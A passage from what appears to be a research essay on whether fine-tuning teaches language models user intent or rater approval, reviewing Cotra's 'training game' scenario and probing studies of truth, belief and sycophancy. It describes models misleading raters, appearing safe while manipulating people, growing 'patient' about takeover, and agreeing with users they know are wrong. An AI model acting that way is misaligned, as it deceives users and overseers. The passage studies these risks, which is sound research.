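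This protection depends on the assistant being able to solve the problem. If it can't, it gains from finding a broken program that passes, and the 15 cases start to matter. The protection also disappears if the rater prefers the worse answer, for example because it is more flattering or more confident. The pressure towards approval should therefore be greatest on tasks near the limit of what the model can do, and on questions where raters consistently prefer something other than what users need.

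### The case that approval wins

Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge*, made the best-known case that fit will decide which concept fine-tuning uses. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), she imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model, Alex, on many difficult tasks using human feedback and other measures of performance. She assumes that Magma races to build the most powerful model it can, that this kind of training keeps working as models grow, and that Magma takes only basic safety measures. She chose the assumptions about racing and safety to make the scenario clear, and didn't claim they would come true.

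In Cotra's scenario, Alex comes to understand that it is a model in training and how its designers think. Because people make systematic errors of judgement, Alex can sometimes earn more reward by misleading them than by being honest. Cotra concludes that training will therefore teach it to "play the training game", which means appearing safe at all times while manipulating people when that earns more reward.

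She also expects Magma to give Alex a large negative reward if it catches an attempted takeover, and thinks this would probably make Alex more patient. The same thing can happen on a small scale with the coding assistant. If a reviewer notices the missing leap years and starts rejecting such functions, the correction rules out "code that the old reviewer passes" but fits "code that the new reviewer passes" and "code that works" equally well.

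I find the incentive in Cotra's scenario hard to dispute, given her assumptions.

Her conclusion also requires that the disputed cases come up often enough in training, and that Alex tries the dishonest answer often enough, for the reward to change its general behaviour. A model that rarely tries to mislead people gets little reward for doing so. Both frequencies depend on the particular training run, so we can't determine them from the scenario.

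In *What Values May an AI Learn?*, Simon Skade makes a more detailed argument about simplicity. He considers a chatbot with a separate component, the critic, which learns to predict reward by reading the chatbot's internal "thoughts". To favour honesty, the critic needs a comparison between the chatbot's text and the chatbot's own beliefs. The chatbot has probably already made that comparison, because it helps to predict how the user will react. For the same reason, it has probably also compared the text with what it thinks the user believes. The two comparisons are about equally simple for the critic to use.

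The second comparison predicts reward better. If the chatbot says something false and the user doesn't notice, the reward is higher than a critic that favours honesty would predict, so training weakens the critic's reliance on honesty. Training has the same effect when the user wrongly rejects something true. Skade concludes that "say what the user believes is true" would outcompete honesty, and that the critic might never learn honesty. He thinks "do what the human wants" does even worse. He takes it to mean what people would like if they knew all the consequences, which seems harder to compute than whether they will like a piece of text and predicts reward less well.

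He warns against assuming that training will find the solution that seems natural to us. His example is an experiment by the biologist Michael Wade, who repeatedly selected groups of insects for low population. The adults evolved to eat eggs and larvae rather than to breed less.

If the two comparisons are about equally simple, the worked example supports Skade, because a few disputed labels would then be enough to decide between them. But his critic starts with no training, and he says current language models don't work this way. He thinks that starting from human reasoning is probably a large part of why current models are mostly nice, and that this influence might fade with more reinforcement learning. His argument therefore applies most directly to a future kind of system. For current models, it shows that honesty isn't obviously simpler than telling users what they already believe, but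 it doesn't show that training replaces a tendency towards honesty that the model already has.

### The case that it need not

Developers could try to keep disputed labels rare. Christiano and colleagues estimate that if an honest reporter needs only 10,000 examples to learn, training can work with an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. The 2% in the worked example is 200 times that limit. They suggest penalizing an answer only if it is clearly worse than an alternative, and using an AI critic to point out how a person's judgement might be wrong, so that people can decline to judge doubtful cases. They think label errors are easier to deal with than the simplicity of the human simulator, but note that other researchers see the errors as the core difficulty.

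Disputed labels can also arise without mistakes. A reader of *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* pointed out that a question usually has many correct answers in different words, and that matching the wording a person would choose requires understanding that person well. The first stage of fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce written answers, therefore rewards predicting the writer even if every answer is true. Christiano proposed penalizing only clearly worse answers, partly because this would remove much of that pressure.

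Removing every disputed label would leave the concepts tied in fit, so simplicity and ease of reading would have to break the tie. Adding disputed cases with correct labels is more promising, much as moving the coin in a few training levels helped the CoinRun agent. If a careful second rater labels the 200 programs that the first rater misjudges, the same formula gives the intended concept a lead of 1,300 bits over "the first rater approves". The remaining rival is "the second rater approves". Christiano hoped that an elaborate labelling process, with AI systems helping people to judge, would take a model more bits to simulate than one person's answers. His made-up figures are 2,000 bits for the elaborate process and 1,000 for the simple one, both far below the 10,000 for honesty. Honesty comes out ahead only when the elaborate process is combined with his two-output remedy, in which the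 agreement requirement saves about 10,000 bits. He called the set of assumptions behind this "somewhat-heroic".

Alternatively, the model may adopt the intended concept early and keep it. If pretraining has given it a helpful character, as Marks and colleagues propose, and that character already earns high ratings, fine-tuning has little left to change. Skade mentions a deliberate version, in which developers teach good values early and then stop training the critic before it learns to value reward directly.

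The length of training matters here. Once the model handles the cases where intent and approval agree, those cases change it little, and raters' random errors tend to cancel out. Their predictable errors keep pushing the model in the same direction, so they make up a growing share of what it still has to learn. Christiano expects that if developers keep adding data with such errors and don't filter them out, training will end with the instrumental policy, however strong the model's initial preference for honesty. An early attachment to intent could still last through a limited amount of reinforcement learning, especially if the assistant seldom produces answers that would exploit its raters. That is less reassuring for a model whose developers keep training it with the same raters for years.

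Some of the disagreement is about whether simplicity arguments can predict anything, since there is no agreed measure of simplicity. Christiano and colleagues first suggest that the direct translator should be simpler, because it only has to define human concepts and not the relationships between them, and then describe cases in which it is more complex. Skade adds that what is simple for a network to learn probably doesn't match what seems simple to us. By a similar counting argument, if many more possible models seek approval than act on intent, training will probably produce one that seeks approval. That would follow if training drew models at random, but it starts from one pretrained network and moves a limited distance, so the number of alternatives elsewhere matters little.

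These doubts weaken the claim that fine-tuning favors approval when the labels are perfect, because that claim rests entirely on simplicity. They weaken the argument from label errors much less. Gradient descent reduces the loss, and a model that predicts its raters' mistakes has a lower loss whatever the right measure of simplicity is.

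## Probing studies of truth and of what people believe

The arguments about label errors and simplicity depend on a model having both a concept of what is true and a concept of what people believe or would say. Researchers have looked for both in models' activations. A probe trained on statements that researchers already know to be true or false could track either concept, because a well-informed person would label those statements the same way. Training a probe on code that passes its tests leaves the same ambiguity. Researchers can tell the two concepts apart only with cases in which somebody is wrong.

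### A search for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find the truth in a model's activations without human labels. They relied on the logical constraint that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, starts from yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" The researchers write out each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and record the model's activations for both versions. They subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" version and do the same for "No", so that a probe can't simply read the last word. They then train a probe to turn the activations into a probability that the text is true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. Training makes this quantity as small as possible,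 averaged over all the questions:

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The left-hand term, the consistency condition, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always gave 0.5 would satisfy it, so the right-hand term penalizes hedging and is zero only if one of the probabilities is 0. The formula sorts the answers into two groups but does not show which group is true. In their tests, the researchers used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

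On average, over ten datasets and five models, the probes answered 71.2% of the questions correctly. Comparing the probabilities that the models themselves gave to the two answers was right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained on the correct answers was right 83.7% of the time. When the prompt began with a series of wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe may have found what the model knew rather than what it was about to say, but the drop may also have come only from an unfamiliar kind of prompt, since Burns and colleagues noticed that starting with correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models.

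### Why the method can find Alice's opinion instead

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy the consistency condition. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy it perfectly.

Suppose the questions ask whether film reviews are positive, and the property is whether a character called Alice thinks so. Let the probe give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 if she does, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 if she doesn't. The probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the formula are zero. A probe that follows the real sentiment of the reviews also scores zero. The formula therefore doesn't favor the truth over Alice's opinion, even if she is wrong half the time.

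The proof doesn't establish that a simple probe could find Alice's opinion in a real model's activations, so Farquhar and colleagues tested this, mainly on Chinchilla, a pretrained model with 70 billion parameters. They introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then added "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" to each review at random. Contrast-Consistent Search and two other methods that use no labels predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the sentiment of the review poorly. When they instead ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed" at random, accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, the same as guessing, and many of the probes sorted the reviews perfectly by the random word.

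The pretrained model's activations still contained the real sentiment as well as Alice's opinion, and the method found whichever stood out more. A plot of the activations showed two large clusters for Alice's two opinions, with smaller groups for the real sentiment inside them, and probes trained on correct labels worked well in all the experiments. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), a follow-up study, identifies the original method's hidden assumption that knowledge is the most prominent feature left after the researchers remove the difference between "Yes" and "No".

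Farquhar and colleagues point out that their probe may have detected only whether the word at the end of the prompt matched the word after "Alice thinks it is", rather than Alice's opinion as such. Another of their experiments is less open to this objection. The prompt contained examples in which Alice always gave the wrong topic for texts about companies, because she doesn't like capitalism, followed by a new text she had not yet answered. Almost half of the probes from Contrast-Consistent Search predicted Alice's wrong answer for company texts. They differed from the rest only in their random starting values. The two other methods mostly predicted the right topic.

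Adding more logical conditions would probably not solve the problem, because a sensible person's beliefs obey logic too. Burns suggested that a model would have only a few features resembling truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many such features, because representing the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text. Even one feature representing someone else's beliefs would be enough to cause the problem.

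### Models that make mistakes for Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, studied what a probe detects when a model has learned to give wrong answers. They fine-tuned eight pretrained models of up to 12 billion parameters on each of twelve datasets separately, producing 96 "quirky" models. The training answers were correct when the prompt contained the name Alice and contained a systematic mistake when the name was Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

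The researchers trained probes only on Alice's prompts, where the correct answer and the model's output agree. A probe trained this way might learn to read either the correct answer or what the model is about to output. Testing the probe on Bob's prompts, where the two can differ, shows which one it learned.

The probes were scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a true item above a false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a probe that gets everything backwards scores 0. In the middle layers, the probes usually still identified the correct answer in Bob's prompts, even though the model's output was wrong. The best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between Bob's prompts and Alice's.

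In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. They used a scale from 0.53, the score of a probe that had learned Bob's answers, to 0.87, the score of a probe trained on correct labels for Alice's questions. The best method scored 0.79, about three-quarters of the way up.

In later layers, the probes sometimes switched to following the model's output. The final layer still encoded the truth, since a probe trained there on correct labels in Bob's prompts scored 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice's. But a probe trained only on Alice's prompts no longer found it reliably. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend using the earliest layer at which a probe nearly matches its best performance on the kind of question it was trained on. These results give some support to the idea that a direct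 translator can read its answer from earlier layers than a human simulator can.

Contrast-Consistent Search did worse than most of the probes trained with labels. It recovered 54% of the gap in the harder test when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when trained on all the questions at once, the training method its inventors intended. In its favour, it rarely switched to following Bob.

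The quirky models represent the right answer even while they output a wrong one, which is encouraging for efforts to recover the truth from models that give wrong answers. But the truth may be easier to recover in this experiment than after ordinary fine-tuning. Alice's prompts trained the models to keep computing correct answers, and Bob's mistakes follow odd rules that few people would use. Real raters often make common mistakes that appear throughout the pretraining text.

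### What a character believes

A model could reproduce Bob's mistakes without representing Bob as a person with beliefs. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for representations of people's beliefs, using short stories in which a character may be mistaken. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker then swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. In the other, she believes the false statement "the pitcher contains oat milk".

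The researchers gave each story and statement to Mistral-7B-Instruct, a chat model, and trained probes on the activations of its attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another. Some probes predicted whether the statement was true in the story, and others predicted whether the main character believed it. Probes on many heads predicted truth accurately. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at predicting the character's belief, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. Some heads carried information about both, so a single probe could distinguish all four combinations of true or false and believed or not believed.

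Zhu and colleagues then steered two chat models while the models answered questions about what the characters believed. The table gives the share of correct answers. Its last column gives the share of scenarios in which a model was right both when the character was well informed and when the character was mistaken.

| Model and steering | Character is right | Character is mistaken | Both correct |
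|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no steering | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral, toward "the character believes it" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Mistral, away from "it is true" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Mistral, toward "believed but not true" | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek, no steering | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek, toward "believed but not true" | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Steering toward the character's belief alone had almost no effect, possibly because the signal for what was true overpowered it. Steering along the direction that contrasts belief with truth had a large effect on Mistral, so its answers depend on something close to that distinction. The DeepSeek result is less impressive because steering improved its answers about mistaken characters but worsened its answers about well-informed ones, and the share of scenarios it got entirely right barely changed. This is what one would expect if steering had mostly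 pushed the model toward one kind of answer.

The study is good evidence that a model can represent what a person believes separately from the facts. Zhu and colleagues treat the facts of the story as the model's own belief. That description is generous, because the story states the facts outright. A rater who overlooks leap years is a harder case than Noor, because the prompt wouldn't include what the rater missed, and the model would have to infer it from what it knows about people.

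### How far a truth direction carries

Light fine-tuning can more easily point at a concept of truth if one direction covers many kinds of statement. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports preliminary evidence that capable models have consistent truth directions and weaker models don't. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found tighter limits on these directions in four chat models with between 2 and 9 billion parameters. Most of its reported numbers come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers.

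Researchers trained probes on simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onward, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind. On negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", they had an AUROC of about 0 between layers 4 and 10, so they classified nearly every true statement as false and nearly every false one as true. The problem went away in the middle layers. Testing the probes only at layer 7 and only on affirmative statements would have missed this failure.

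The probes did worse on harder tasks at every depth. At layer 25, probes trained on simple facts also worked for negations and for pairs of facts, but not for statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. So the model's activations contained information about the longer lists, but not along the direction that worked for the shorter ones. Probes trained on equations with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, averaged 0.96 on simple statements about cities, but probes trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three.

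Putting "Is the following correct?" before each statement also changed the results. The directions for simple facts were almost at right angles to those found without the question, and probes for arithmetic carried over better to facts about cities. Earlier work reviewed by Poulis and colleagues suggests that training on more datasets partly helps, since a probe trained on more than 40 generalizes better than a probe trained on one. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, found that their probes for agreeing with false claims carried over to agreeing with opinions far better in a Gemma chat model than in a Llama one.

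These results are evidence against a single, simple truth direction that developers could identify once and then rely on. They are weaker evidence about what information the models encode. Poulis and colleagues used only linear probes on the last token of each statement, and their harder statements were also longer. The models may therefore encode the truth of these statements in a form that the probes couldn't detect.

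### True, or commonly said

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* also warns that such probes may not measure truth. They might, for example, measure what people commonly say, which pretraining teaches directly.

The failure on negated statements is consistent with this suspicion about the early layers. Poulis and colleagues attribute the failure to the difference between affirmative and negative sentences, but a probe that detected only whether a city and a country usually appear together would fail in the same way. It would correctly classify "Paris is in France" as true, but would wrongly classify "Paris is not in Australia" as false because the two names rarely appear together.

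Arithmetic is some evidence that truth probes detect more than how often a sentence appears in text. Few people have written down a given equation with random two-digit numbers, so a direction that separates right sums from wrong ones and also works for cities must depend on something else too. That could still be what a careful person would say. Researchers can't easily rule this out, because they need questions with known answers to check a probe, and a careful person gets those right. Mallen and colleagues point out that questions too hard for human experts would have no ground truth for this check. Burns has proposed looking at how confident the candidate features are on such questions, since a feature for what people would say should stay near 50%, while a feature for the model's own belief could be confident. That might help with a model that knows more than people do, but it is untested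 in the studies described here.

TruthfulQA is a set of questions, designed around common misconceptions, whose answers experts know and most people don't. When Farquhar and colleagues tried their three unsupervised methods on Chinchilla, accuracy on TruthfulQA was poor with an ordinary prompt. It improved when the prompt asked for literal answers that avoid common myths, and true and false answers then separated a little more clearly in the activations. So in at least one pretrained model, on questions where truth and popular belief conflict, truth was not prominent until the prompt asked for it. A probe trained on correct labels did well, but it may have detected either truth or the way false answers in the dataset tend to be phrased.

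### Pretrained models and chat models

Only results from models without further fine-tuning bear directly on what pretraining supplies, and much of this evidence comes from other models.

| Study | Pretrained models | Models with further fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues | T5, GPT-J | UnifiedQA, T0, RoBERTa, DeBERTa |
| Farquhar and colleagues | Chinchilla, T5 | T5-FLAN-XXL |
| Mallen and colleagues | None | 96 quirky models built from Pythia, Llama-2 and Mistral |
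| Zhu and colleagues | None | Mistral and DeepSeek chat models |
| Poulis and colleagues | None | Llama and Gemma chat models |

On T5, Contrast-Consistent Search probes scored 71.5%, compared with 58.8% for the model's own answers. This result and the Chinchilla experiments make it likely that pretraining supplies information about truth and, at least when the prompt describes them, about other people's opinions. Most of the quirky models' information about cities and sums presumably comes from pretraining too, but their fine-tuning included correct answers to the same kinds of question used to test the probes, which may have strengthened the signal the probes detect. All the evidence that models distinguish a character's false belief from the facts comes from chat models. Pretraining is still the likely source of this ability, since stories about mistaken people are common in ordinary text,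 but Zhu and colleagues didn't test versions of the models without fine-tuning.

Farquhar and colleagues did compare a model before and after fine-tuning. In T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, the methods also predicted the character's opinion, but the result was similarly clear only when the character repeated that opinion several times. Fine-tuning may therefore have made the opinion less prominent relative to the review's sentiment, although one pair of models is too little to establish this.

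## What a model represents when it tells users what they want to hear

A chat model can represent the facts and another person's mistaken belief about them at the same time, so it can give a user a wrong answer while its activations still contain the right one. Researchers have tried to find out what in the activations makes a model drop a correct answer to agree with a user. Their findings bear on whether the model acts on intent or approval. If it predicts what will please the user and writes that, it is using approval as a proxy for intent. If it gives too much weight to any answer in the prompt, the fault is much simpler and may have little to do with how it represents people.

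### Building a test from dropped answers

Most of these studies compare conversations in which a model keeps a correct answer with conversations in which it gives one up. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked two small chat models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, the questions in TruthfulQA. After each answer, the user said that it didn't seem right and asked whether the model was sure. Gemma kept a correct answer on 31% of the questions and switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one on 21%. It was wrong both times on 36% and corrected a mistake on 11%.

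Only switches from correct to incorrect count as sycophancy here, because a model that was wrong from the start may not know the answer. Gemma's sycophancy rate was therefore about 21 out of 52, or 40%.

The researchers then train a probe on the activations from the two kinds of conversation, or compute a direction from them. To test whether the model uses the signal, they can steer the model, ablate a component (set its output to zero), or patch a component (replace its output with the output it gave on a different prompt).

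Genadi and colleagues trained a probe on Gemma's residual stream, the running total of activations that every layer adds to. The probe distinguished the two kinds of conversation with 99.6% accuracy at layer 15, but steering the residual stream had little effect. Steering selected attention heads in the middle layers worked better. The table gives the share of correct first answers that each model dropped.

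| Intervention | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| An instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random direction, attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe's direction, attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| Probe's direction, residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |

The effect on Gemma is modest, and in Llama a random direction produced about a third of the improvement. The probe's near-perfect accuracy is less impressive than it looks because the conversations in the researchers' example pair are identical until the model's second reply, so a probe could do well by detecting an apology. One steered model still told the user they were right to question it and apologized, but then repeated its correct answer. A model can therefore apologize without dropping its answer, and one direction trained on both behaviors could be tracking either.

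### One behaviour or several

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) separates three behaviours that are easy to confuse. Sycophantic agreement is agreeing with a user's false claim, such as 18 − 12 = 5, when the model gives the right answer if nobody has suggested a wrong one. Genuine agreement is agreeing with a correct claim, such as 18 − 12 = 6. Sycophantic praise is flattering the user, for example by calling them brilliant, whether or not their claim is right.

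The researchers used arithmetic problems and simple facts to compute a direction for each of three behaviours: sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise. They compared the directions by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. In Qwen3-30B, the cosine between the two agreement directions was about 0.99 in the early layers and about 0.07 by layer 25. The cosine between the praise direction and either agreement direction stayed below 0.2 in every layer. Steering Qwen toward sycophantic agreement changed the rate of that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, while the more affected of the other two changed by 1.0 point.

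That steering result is weaker evidence for two separate kinds of agreement than it seems. Half of the users' claims were true, and before steering the model already agreed with all of those and almost none of the false ones. Steering toward a single "agree with the user" direction would also have raised agreement with false claims without changing agreement with true claims, which had no room to rise. Steering away from genuine agreement has the same problem, because agreement with false claims was already near zero and could hardly fall.

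A test on questions from TruthfulQA is more informative because the unsteered model agreed with misinformation from the user in 49.8% of its answers, so steering could raise or lower that rate. Steering along the direction for genuine agreement changed genuine agreement 2.9 times as much as it changed the most affected other behaviour. This supports some separation between the behaviours, though less than the controlled tests suggest.

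The two kinds of agreement differ only in whether the user's claim is true. Their directions may therefore separate in the middle layers because the model represents truth there, as Mallen and colleagues found in their quirky models. "Sycophantic agreement" could then combine two things the model represents anyway, that it is agreeing and that the claim is false. The evidence that praise is distinct from agreement doesn't have this problem, but its main weakness is that the researchers themselves wrote the praise into the responses.

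Sycophantic agreement may take different forms. In the study by Baez and colleagues, the model first corrects a false claim or stays neutral on an opinion, and the user then pushes back. The probes' AUROC scores measure how well each form predicts the other.

| Model | Probe trained on | Tested on false claims | Tested on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | False claims | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Opinions | 0.87 | 0.93 |
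| Llama-3.1-8B | False claims | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Opinions | 0.70 | 0.92 |

The steering directions for the two forms of sycophancy had a cosine of +0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. Steering Llama with the direction from the same form changed the sycophancy rate by 22 points for false claims and 59 points for opinions, while the direction from the other form changed it by 11 and 19. Yet a single probe trained on a mixture of both forms scored 0.92 on each in Llama, which is possible because a direction between two perpendicular ones still points partly along both. Baez and colleagues warn that the two sets of conversations probably still differ in ways unrelated to sycophancy, which would make the directions look more distinct than they are.

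Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, looked for different reasons a model might agree with a user. They wrote 948 situations involving social pressure and gave each one to Gemma-2-9B-it with instructions to play different personas. These included one that agrees out of warmth, one that flatters to win approval, one that gives in to avoid conflict, and a neutral one. They subtracted the neutral activations from the others to isolate each persona's effect, and probes could tell the personas apart perfectly from layer 14 onward. GPT-4o-mini, choosing among five options from the text of the responses alone, was right 57.8% of the time.

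The perfect score isn't surprising, since each persona came with different instructions and a probe may simply detect which ones the model received. Probes still reached 96.7% at layer 18 in situations without personas. But those situations also differed in wording, and the researchers acknowledge that the probes may reflect regularities in the text rather than anything like a motive. Removing the persona directions changed the output by less than 7%, so the model doesn't depend on them much.

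Jain and colleagues also report that the neutral version's activations were closest to the conflict-avoiding persona in 84.7% of cases, and conclude that fine-tuning may have made conflict avoidance the model's default. They didn't compare Gemma with its pretrained version, so the resemblance could predate fine-tuning. The approval-seeking persona comes nearest to the proxy concept, but the researchers asked the model to adopt it, so the experiment shows only that a model can play an approval-seeker.

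*Persona Vectors* (2025) introduced an automated way to find directions for character traits, including sycophancy, so that developers can monitor and steer them. Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that steering with a direction computed from mixed examples works because the direction overlaps with several sycophantic behaviours at once. By the same reasoning, a rise along a sycophancy vector during training doesn't show whether the model has become more flattering or more willing to give up correct answers.

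### Where the user's opinion enters

Causal tracing can identify the components responsible for a behavior, whereas directions describe a whole layer's activations. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) applied causal tracing to the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. They used four-choice science questions that the model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after the user said they believed a wrong option.

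Each question came in three versions. The first was the plain question, and the second added "I believe the answer is (B)". The third, a control, gave no opinion but swapped the letters of the correct option and a wrong one, which changed the correct letter from D to B. The model's answer changed to B in both altered versions. Components that matter in both probably look up the answer, and components that matter only in the opinion version probably handle the opinion.

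To find them, Chen and colleagues took the activations from the plain version and patched them into an altered one. Let Δ be the model's score for the original letter minus its score for the new letter. The effect of a patch is then

effect = (Δ patched − Δ altered) / (Δ plain − Δ altered)

An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and an effect of 1 means it fully restored the plain version's preference. In Llama, patching the control had almost no effect before layer 17, where the model begins to retrieve its answer, but patching the opinion version began to work at about layer 12. By then, the user's opinion had reached the position from which the model would write its answer.

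The researchers traced this early effect to a small group of attention heads, which they call opinion heads. Probes on these heads' output could detect the user's wrong answer well but not the correct one. Among the questions on which Llama had followed the user, patching only the four strongest heads reduced the share on which it still did so to 13.5%. In Mistral and Gemma, the signal was spread over more heads, and patching the top ten left 18.6% and 23.0%, respectively.

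Ablation is a harsher test because it removes everything a head does. The table shows the largest effects, in percentage points, of ablating a single opinion head.

| Model | Largest gain in accuracy when the user is wrong | Largest loss in accuracy with no opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44 | 6 |
| Mistral-7B | 16.0 | 4.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.8 | 5.3 |

Ablating several heads together removed most of the sycophancy in Llama with little loss of accuracy. That loss was measured on questions chosen because the model could answer them, so it doesn't show what else the heads do. The users in these prompts were also always wrong. An assistant should often change its answer when a user points out a real mistake, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether ablation makes the model worse at that.

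Chen and colleagues conclude that an opinion head carries a reference, roughly "the option the user means", which later layers look up, rather than simply copying a letter. Eight of Llama's ten strongest opinion heads were the same when the questions had no lettered options, and eight were the same when the user described the answer without using any of its words, for example by calling hydrogen the lightest and most abundant element. Patching an opinion head's output into an unrelated question raised the probability of the original wrong answer only about a fifth as much as patching an answer-retrieving head's output did.

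The mechanism was different when the user expressed doubt ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?") without suggesting another answer. Only four of the ten strongest heads were the same. Several of the heads specific to this kind of pushback strongly encoded the model's original correct answer, which suggests they suppress it. Llama dropped its answer on 38.6% of the questions it knew, Mistral on 10.7% and Gemma on 0.8%, which was too few to analyse.

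### Following a cue or trying to please

The opinion heads are good evidence that models represent what the user thinks the answer is, but they do little to show that the models are trying to please anyone. A student who copies from a neighbour also represents the neighbour's answer, without necessarily trying to please the neighbour.

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) provides the best reason to doubt that pleasing is involved. It compares four cues that can push a model toward a wrong option: a user's opinion, a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, and a worked example with the same question and a wrong label. In chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, patching the same eight heads reversed 69% to 92% of the resulting errors across all four cues, compared with at most 8% for random sets of eight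 heads.

When a model chooses an option because the prompt mentions an irrelevant fact about it, the choice doesn't please anybody. If the same heads produce both that error and agreement with the user, much of what multiple-choice tests measure as sycophancy is probably a general tendency to follow cues. Gupta and colleagues found that these heads play only a modest role in sycophancy when models give free-form answers, so this explanation may not extend to ordinary conversation.

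Other studies test whether the model represents the user's error. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports that, across twelve models from five developers, the same small set of attention heads is active when a model agrees with a false claim and when it lies. It concludes that a model registers that the user is wrong and agrees anyway. When Meta updated its 70-billion-parameter Llama model from version 3.1 to 3.3, sycophancy fell about tenfold, but the shared heads still had their causal effect. Chen and colleagues object that comparing true opinions with false ones is likely to find heads that track truth rather than heads that carry the opinion.

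Models represent sycophancy and truthfulness at least partly separately. Genadi and colleagues compared their sycophancy direction with a direction that earlier researchers had found for truthful answers, and the average cosine similarity between them was −0.22. Steering Gemma along the truthful direction made its first and second answers more accurate, but it still dropped its answers under pressure about as often.

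### Reading what the user wants

The study closest to the distinction between intent and approval examines how models picture the user. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) gave chat models personal questions, such as posts asking whether the writer had behaved badly, and asked them to describe the user's likely state of mind. On datasets of such questions, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase, appearing in 12% to 16% of responses. On a sample of ordinary chat logs, the most common phrases were mostly about creative writing.

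Cheng and colleagues then asked for scores from 0 to 1 on nine assumptions, including that the user wants validation, wants objectivity, or is right. They trained probes to detect these assumptions in the activations and steered along the probes' directions. Validation-seeking and most of the others affected sycophancy as the researchers had predicted. The effect of objectivity-seeking was opposite to their prediction, so the probes may not be measuring exactly the assumptions they are named for.

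The researchers think the models misjudge what users want. They found that people expect more objective and informative responses from an AI than from another person asked the same question. The models learned from conversations between people, where the questioner more often wants reassurance. If the researchers are right, a sycophantic assistant may be using the intended concept, "what the user wants", but estimating it badly, and better estimates could fix the problem without a change of concept.

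A model would need to estimate whether a user wants validation whether it acts on the user's intent or on "what the user would like to hear." Reassurance pleases users who want it, so the same probe fits both concepts. The concepts differ when a user wants a frank verdict but won't enjoy it. Llama-70B gave one person, who had lectured a colleague about their weight, 0.6 for seeking validation and 0.8 for seeking objectivity. The study shows that such scores affect the answer but doesn't determine which concept the model uses to weigh them.

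Other probes are trained to detect approval itself. *BoRP* (2026) estimates users' satisfaction with a conversation from a model's activations after training on 700 expert annotations, so that companies can compare versions of a chatbot cheaply. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) trains probes on 32,000 pairs of replies to identify which one a person chose, using one small family of models that includes a pretrained version. Both papers use a model to judge replies, and neither tests whether the model uses the same information when it writes its own.

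### What is already there before fine-tuning

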